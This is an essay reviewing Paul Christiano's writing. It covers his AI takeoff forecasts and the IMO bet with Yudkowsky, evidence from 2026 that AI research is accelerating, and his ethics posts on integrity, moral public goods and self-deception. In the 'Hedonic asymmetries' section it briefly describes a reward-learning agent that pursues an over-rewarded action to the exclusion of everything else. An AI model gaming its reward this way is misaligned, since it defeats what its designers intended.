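Byrnes rejected the calculation when Christiano first made it. He expected a fast takeoff from a kind of AI that didn't exist yet, so his view implied nothing about income from language models. He added that translation alone was a $60 billion industry, so it had long been obvious that ordinary AI could earn a billion dollars. Christiano answered that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must think ordinary AI will stop short of transforming the world, and should say where it will stop.

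Revenue of $30 billion is strong evidence against the view that AI would remain commercially unimportant until transformative AI arrived, but weak evidence against the view that language models will level off at the importance of the internet, and revenue is still below most of the range in dispute.

Two of Christiano's other forecasts from 2021 have done less well. He thought it very likely that world output would grow 10% in a single year before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky agreed that such growth would look like Christiano's forecast coming true. That hasn't happened yet. Christiano also expected competitors to erode Nvidia's large markup on AI chips, but Nvidia became the world's most valuable company in 2024. As Yudkowsky had argued, a leader can evidently stay ahead for years in a crowded and very profitable market.

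### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one disagreement they could settle by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records their forecasts of whether an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary-school students, between 2022 and 2025. The AI had to be built before the contest and follow the time limits and other conditions of an existing challenge for AI. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Christiano gave a 4% probability to an AI solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth.

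Earlier in their discussion, Yudkowsky had talked about AI having the ability by the end of 2025. Christiano later said on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he hoped to settle the bet by the more precise wording, which required the AI to exist before the contest.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reports that the model worked under the contestants' rules, with two four-and-a-half-hour sessions and no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. A Google DeepMind model also reached the gold standard. Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. The prediction market resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

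Christiano had agreed in advance that Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit for winning, because Yudkowsky had considered the outcome twice as likely as Christiano had, and a factor of two is one bit. If Yudkowsky had been wrong, he would have lost only about an eighth of a bit, because Christiano had given AI a 92% chance of falling short and Yudkowsky had given it a similar 84%.

Before the result, Christiano wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He said he would change his mind less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems, and it didn't solve them. He also warned that the bet was weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because companies had invested little in proving theorems.

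Christiano misjudged how soon AI would reach gold, which is evidence against his sense of the pace. But progress was still fairly gradual, since Google DeepMind's systems had reached the silver standard a year earlier, one point short of gold.

### Signs of acceleration in 2026

The most relevant evidence now comes from AI research, where the crossover should appear first. In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of training. Pachocki (2026) proposed this loss as a common measure for AI companies in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly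 seven times as fast.

A sudden change of slope is consistent with Christiano's 2021 prediction that progress would speed up rather abruptly when a fast-growing AI contribution overtook a slower-growing human one. But the change may have a more ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but can't rule it out.

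Loss is also a poor guide to impact. Mowshowitz notes that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress came mostly from later stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own falling loss curve and stressed that loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems. When OpenAI's figures came out, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A smooth loss curve would therefore not establish the impact premise, nor does a bend in the curve refute it.

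METR's assessment of Anthropic, also from November, addresses the crossover more directly. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

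Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4%. They now expect that, unless the industry deliberately slows down, an AI company will be able to do better in 2027 with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers working without AI.

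It is uncertain whether AI caused the acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index of AI capabilities began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and again credited reasoning models. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 change came from OpenAI's models, and that progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Each company may have had a one-time gain from the same new kind of training, at different times.

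If METR is right, AI has become useful for AI research, though in a limited way, before becoming superhuman at it. Christiano predicted that order, so it would support his answer on self-improvement. The forecast for 2027 fits his view less well. AI could improve gradually by his standards and still get ahead of the economy so quickly that the takeoff fails his test for a slow one. Slow deployment might let the takeoff meet his definition, because factories and power stations take years to build however good the AI is. The economic transformation would then be gradual, but much of it would come after the most powerful systems had been built.

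## Honesty, public goods and the evolution of pleasure and pain

Several of Christiano's posts on ethics are about choices that are best for one person on one occasion but work badly as a general policy. For example, a consequentialist who breaks promises whenever that seems useful loses people's trust and can then do much less good.

### The rule in "Integrity for consequentialists"

In *Integrity for consequentialists*, from November 2016, Christiano describes how he tries to make decisions. He picks the option whose consequences he likes best, but he pretends that choosing an option makes everyone know that he is the kind of person who chooses it.

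The man who promised to help a friend move house can serve as an example, with invented numbers. His help is worth 5, and the more useful thing he could do that day is worth 8, so on a direct comparison breaking the promise gains 3. Under Christiano's rule, the man also counts what would have been lost if his friend had known all along that he would drop the promise for something slightly better. The friend would have hired movers, and would have relied on him less in other matters too. If that loss is 6, breaking the promise loses 3 overall, and he should turn up.

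The same calculation can favor breaking a promise. If the man could save a stranger's life that day, worth 1,000 on the same scale, the extra 6 would not change the decision. Christiano says he gives his word a lot of weight but doesn't treat it as absolute. He would also probably lie if refusing to answer a question would reveal what he wanted to hide. A commenter suggested declining some harmless questions too, so that a refusal would reveal nothing.

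When deciding whether to pass on a friend's secret, Christiano imagines that doing so would mean the friend had never told him, even though it can't change the past. He then asks how bad it would have been not to be told. Usually it would have been worse than missing whatever he could gain by passing the secret on.

The idea goes back to Rational Altruist, where Christiano (2013), in *Consequentialist-recommendation consequentialism*, proposed a theory that recommends whichever act would have the best consequences if the theory recommended it. Nobody would confide in a follower of a theory that recommends betraying confidences, so the theory recommends keeping them. The 2016 rule concerns a person's character rather than a theory's recommendations, so it makes sense even among friends who have never heard of the theory.

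### Why pretend that everyone knows?

Many people will never actually find out what he chose. Christiano answers that they still base their expectations of him on something, such as their past dealings with him or with similar people, his reputation, or their reading of his character. Each of these gives him some reason to behave well. For example, a betrayal may damage his reputation, and a person who is willing to betray a friend may show it in his manner beforehand. Christiano argues that because these influences together account for everything people expect of him, adding up the reasons they give him to behave well leads to about the same answer as pretending that everyone knows what he chose.

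This last step is too quick. The influences may fully explain a friend's opinion, but some of them depend only loosely on the decision Christiano is making now. A friend who is a poor judge of character will trust honest and dishonest people about equally. Some influences also matter only on an unusual view of rational choice. Christiano follows updateless decision theory, in which a person acts on the policy that would have looked best before they learned the facts in front of them. He accepts that the best level of integrity for himself may be slightly below 100%. He rounds it up because he loses little by doing so and it helps the people around him.

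He also argues that a low chance of being caught is a weaker reason to behave badly than it seems. Suppose Alice has a 50% chance of noticing Bob's bad behavior in one situation and a 5% chance in another. If her opinion of him drops ten times as much when she notices it in the second, the expected damage is the same in both, because 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 × 10. Christiano expects something close to this, since Alice needs a penalty ten times as large to deter Bob, and she learns more from each case when she catches so few people. A critic in the comments replied that observers can rarely tell what odds Bob thought he faced. That makes an exact tenfold difference unlikely, though people seem to judge sneaky behavior especially harshly.

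### Hostile groups and firm rules

In *Taking integrity literally*, Hoffman endorses something similar to Christiano's rule but asks how it would apply to someone hiding Anne Frank's family in the attic. "Everyone" then includes Nazi neighbors, who would be very disappointed to learn what kind of person lived next door. Christiano replied that the person only has to imagine the neighbors learning that he would act subversively if he were a dissident, not that he is one. Hoffman answered that this would also be dangerous for Nazis to know, because they distrusted anyone who thought independently, even people who largely agreed with them.

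The rule would surely still favor hiding the family, since their lives matter far more than the neighbors' good opinion. Hoffman objects that this opinion should have almost no moral weight, whereas under the rule a group can give its opinion more weight by punishing dissent more harshly. Christiano's post partly answers this, because he promises to be someone others are glad to have dealt with only to the extent that he wants to deal with them. This lets him exclude the Nazis, but it doesn't give him a general way to recognize hostile pressure. Hoffman suspects the answer is to distinguish the parts of a relationship in which people try to share information from those in which they try to hide it. Sorting people into friends and enemies wouldn't be enough, because even enemies cooperate on matters such as surrender.

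Christiano doesn't want to solve the problem with firm rules. He observes that the people he knows who take promises most seriously hardly ever make any. He thinks an ally who keeps only the letter of their promises is barely more useful than one with no scruples.

*Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints*, an essay from 2022, defends firm rules on consequentialist grounds. It describes two excellent surgeons in a city that is short of organs for transplant. Andrew finds murder unthinkable. Bob also refrains from killing patients for their organs, but only because he thinks the risk of discovery is too high. Most people would rather have Andrew operate on them, because Bob might misjudge the risk or correctly conclude that he could kill a particular patient without being discovered.

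Christiano's rule would rule out the undetectable murder, since Bob would have to decide as if everyone would know about it. It protects patients less against errors in Bob's reasoning, and he might one day find an argument for dropping the rule itself. The essay therefore suggests that consequentialists could learn to value integrity for its own sake. Readers asked why consequentialists wouldn't fake this, and one reply was that faking is hard because people can partly see each other's motives. It is less clear how anyone could make such a change permanent, since the essay offers little beyond the advice to stop overriding ordinary moral intuitions.

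Christiano has moved some way in this direction. Six years after his post, he still broadly endorsed it, but he no longer thought such principles should be judged only by their consequences. He suspected that his earlier attempts to justify ordinary morality by its consequences had involved some motivated reasoning. He had also become more reluctant to retaliate. In the original post he accepted revenge that did no direct good, but he now mostly limited it to people who had accepted a penalty in advance, for example by signing a contract or paying a deposit.

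### A kingdom of nobles and peasants

"Moral public goods" (2020) describes how individual calculation about giving can also lead to a result that nobody wants. A public good is something people benefit from whether or not they pay for it, such as street lighting. A *moral public good* is something many people want for moral reasons but none of them finds worth funding alone.

Christiano imagines a kingdom with 1,000 nobles and a million peasants, where each noble earns 10,000 times as much as a peasant. Each noble cares about himself as much as about all the peasants combined, so he values one peasant's welfare a millionth as much as his own. Welfare grows with the logarithm of income, so an extra dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble.

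Suppose a peasant earns $1 and a noble earns $10,000. If one noble gives away $1, the peasants gain 10,000 times as much welfare as he loses, but he cares about each of them a million times less than about himself. He therefore values their gain at only 0.01 times his own loss, so he keeps the money. If the king takes $1 from each of the 1,000 nobles, each noble still loses only $1, but the peasants receive $1,000. Each noble values that gain at 10 times his own loss, so he supports the tax.

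If the king takes x dollars from each noble and divides the money among the peasants, each peasant gains x/1,000 dollars. A noble then wants to maximize

log(10,000 − x) + log(1 + x/1,000)

The first term is his own welfare and the second is his concern for the peasants. The sum is highest at x = 4,500, a tax of 45%. Each noble then has $5,500 and each peasant has $5.50, so the two groups have the same total.

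Christiano wrote that the nobles would prefer a 90% tax to no tax, but at that rate they are almost indifferent between the two. A noble would keep $1,000 while each peasant had $10, and in the formula his loss exactly cancels their gain. He comes out very slightly ahead only if he also receives an equal share of the money. This possible mistake hardly affects Christiano's conclusion. He thinks the argument supports redistributing roughly 30% to 70% of income, but not the 99% it might take to have no billionaires.

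The result depends heavily on the nobles' share of income. With only 100 nobles, the two groups would start with equal total incomes and the nobles would want no tax at all. Christiano acknowledged that no small group in the real world earns 90% of the income, and he offered a more realistic version with a billion rich people and a billion poor people. In this version, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to the poor, and each rich person cares about themselves five times as much as about all the poor together. A rich person who gives a dollar alone gets back 0.00000002 units of value for each unit given up, while taking a dollar from every rich person returns 20.

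Christiano uses this gap to argue against the libertarian economist David Friedman. In *The Machinery of Freedom*, Friedman argues that if almost everyone wants the hungry to have food, someone kind will feed them without the state. But people can sincerely want this and still find that their own gift isn't worth making. Christiano concludes that compulsion helps feed the hungry because it makes everyone pay at once.

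He also thinks the example helps explain ordinary generosity. People who give small sums to distant strangers are hard to describe as consequentialists. If they value themselves more than ten million times as much as a stranger, almost no donation makes sense, but if they value themselves less than that, the world's billions of strangers together matter so much that the donors should gladly give up their whole future to make everyone else's life slightly better. Christiano suggests that people give to the poor in the same spirit as they chip in for a local park, even though one contribution makes little difference.

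### Wei Dai's objection about foreign aid

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, doubted that people treat reducing poverty as a public good. He asked why governments do so little to coordinate on foreign aid when they negotiate over pollution, infectious disease and arms control. Nobody enforces the international aid target of 0.7% of national income, and aid from rich countries had fallen as a share of their income since 1960.

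The size of the donors also seemed to conflict with Christiano's account, which implies that small countries should give a smaller share of their income because, acting alone, they can do little about world poverty. Yet the most generous countries on the list Dai consulted were the United Arab Emirates, Norway, Luxembourg and Sweden, at around 0.9%. Another commenter suggested that small countries would often top such a list by chance. In that case they should often come last too, but when he checked, he found Thailand, Taiwan, Russia and Romania at the bottom.

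Christiano replied that governments coordinate badly on most things, so the lack of a binding aid treaty is weak evidence about what their citizens want. He thought countries were keeping their climate promises no better than their aid promises. But he agreed that Americans don't want to spend very much on aid.

This answer is reasonable about treaties but poor about Norway and Sweden. Their generosity suggests that differences in how much people care matter more than coordination. Dai's evidence therefore weakens the post's explanation of how countries behave. It weakens the argument for taxation less, because that argument is about what people should support if they do have such preferences.

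### Forethought's extension

In February 2026 the research group Forethought applied the idea to a future with superintelligent AI in *Moral public goods are a big deal*. In its example, a million people each own a distant galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as happy civilizations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, so if they act alone, they all choose simulations. If they all agree to switch, each person gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of the shared good, which together are worth 1,000 times as much to them.

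A dictator who owned everything would have nobody to make this deal with. Forethought therefore tentatively favors spreading power widely while keeping governments able to tax. It had hoped that voluntary contracts could replace taxes, but found that people have too strong an incentive to let others pay. In one calculation, 100 million people consider a contract that takes effect if 90% of them sign. Each signer would pay $1 for a benefit worth $900, yet the chance that enough people sign is about 0.001%. This supports Christiano against David Friedman, at least for contracts people get only one chance to sign.

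Forethought traces the basic idea to Milton Friedman, David Friedman's father, who wrote in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that people might all be willing to help relieve poverty "provided everyone else did". The economists Hochman and Rodgers developed the idea in 1969.

One of Forethought's caveats is also a problem for Christiano's original argument. Some people may spend a fixed share of their money on shared goods, however much good each dollar does. A person who gives away 2% of their income may still give 2% after learning that their charity is 100 times as effective as they thought. A tax that multiplies the effect of their dollar gives such a person no reason to contribute more. Forethought thinks people typically behave this way today, and shows that such behavior can result from a bargain between a person's selfish and altruistic parts.

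Christiano had told Dai that he liked to think of altruism in much the same way, as a faction that controls some percentage of a person's resources. He thought the choice of description made no difference to his post. Forethought's result suggests that it can, because nobles with a fixed altruistic share would have no reason to vote for a tax larger than what they were already willing to give.

### Self-deception and honest organizations

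In *If we can't lie to others, we will lie to ourselves*, Christiano (2016) argues that many biases come from a strong desire to look good combined with a limited ability to lie. Suppose a man sets out ten minutes late to meet a friend at noon. If he says he will arrive at 12:10 and does, the friend blames him for all ten minutes. If he says 12:05 and arrives at 12:10, the friend blames him for five minutes and attributes the other five to bad luck. He doesn't want to lie, so he benefits from sincerely believing that he will arrive by 12:05.

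Hoffman used to make this mistake and mostly stopped by picturing the journey without hoping for any particular result. He now often arrives earlier than his revised estimate, which he thinks should be impossible if Christiano is right. He may be wrong about that, since arriving early also makes a good impression, but his experience suggests that people can correct the bias.

"Honest organizations" considers how an institution could make people believe what it says. A company developing AI may want to assure a competitor that it is following safety rules, though the competitor can't see inside the company. Christiano proposes building on the honesty of individuals. If the staff are unwilling to lie and know what the company has promised, its leaders would need the help of many reluctant people to deceive anyone. Leaders could still mislead outsiders about anything they hid from the staff.

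### "Decision theory and dynamic inconsistency"

This post returns to the updateless reasoning behind the integrity rule. People are dynamically inconsistent when their circumstances or information change and they choose against the plan they preferred earlier. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong reference page, gives the example of people who repeatedly snooze their alarms.

Christiano discusses a puzzle with two transparent boxes. The small one contains $1,000. A very accurate predictor put $10,000 in the big one only if it predicted that the player would leave the small box alone, whatever they saw in the big one. Taking the small box always adds $1,000 to what the player can already see in the big one. Yet players who reason this way will usually find the big box empty.

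Christiano thinks the player's values change on seeing that the box is empty. Before looking, the player cares about every version of themselves who might face the boxes, including those who find $10,000, but afterwards cares only about the version who found the box empty. He thinks people would do better to prevent this change if they could. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, doubts that rationality requires consistency over time. He doesn't regard a person at different times as a single decision-maker, so a player who takes the $1,000 after seeing the empty box needn't be making a mistake.

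### "Hedonic asymmetries"

In this 2020 post, Christiano asks why it seems so much harder to create extremely good experiences than extremely bad ones. People get bored with pleasure but not with suffering, and many feel that joy, unlike suffering, matters little unless it is real and meaningful.

He explains this with an AI agent that learns by seeking rewards. Suppose the agent has 1,000 possible actions and its designer sets the reward for one of them wrongly. If the reward is too low, the agent avoids that action and still has 999 others, but if it is too high, the agent may do nothing else. Animals evolved under a similar risk, because one that found a way to feel wonderful without eating or mating would leave fewer descendants. Boredom and a distaste for empty pleasures prevent this. Animals needed much less protection against excessive pain, because they don't seek it out.

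Christiano finds this fairly hopeful. Evolution only had to stop our ancestors from finding the shortcuts, and future people may be clever enough to get around its defenses. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the "evolutionary asymmetry objection" against suffering-focused ethics* gives a reason for caution about such arguments. If intense suffering helped animals compete, it might also help future beings compete, even if much better experiences are possible.
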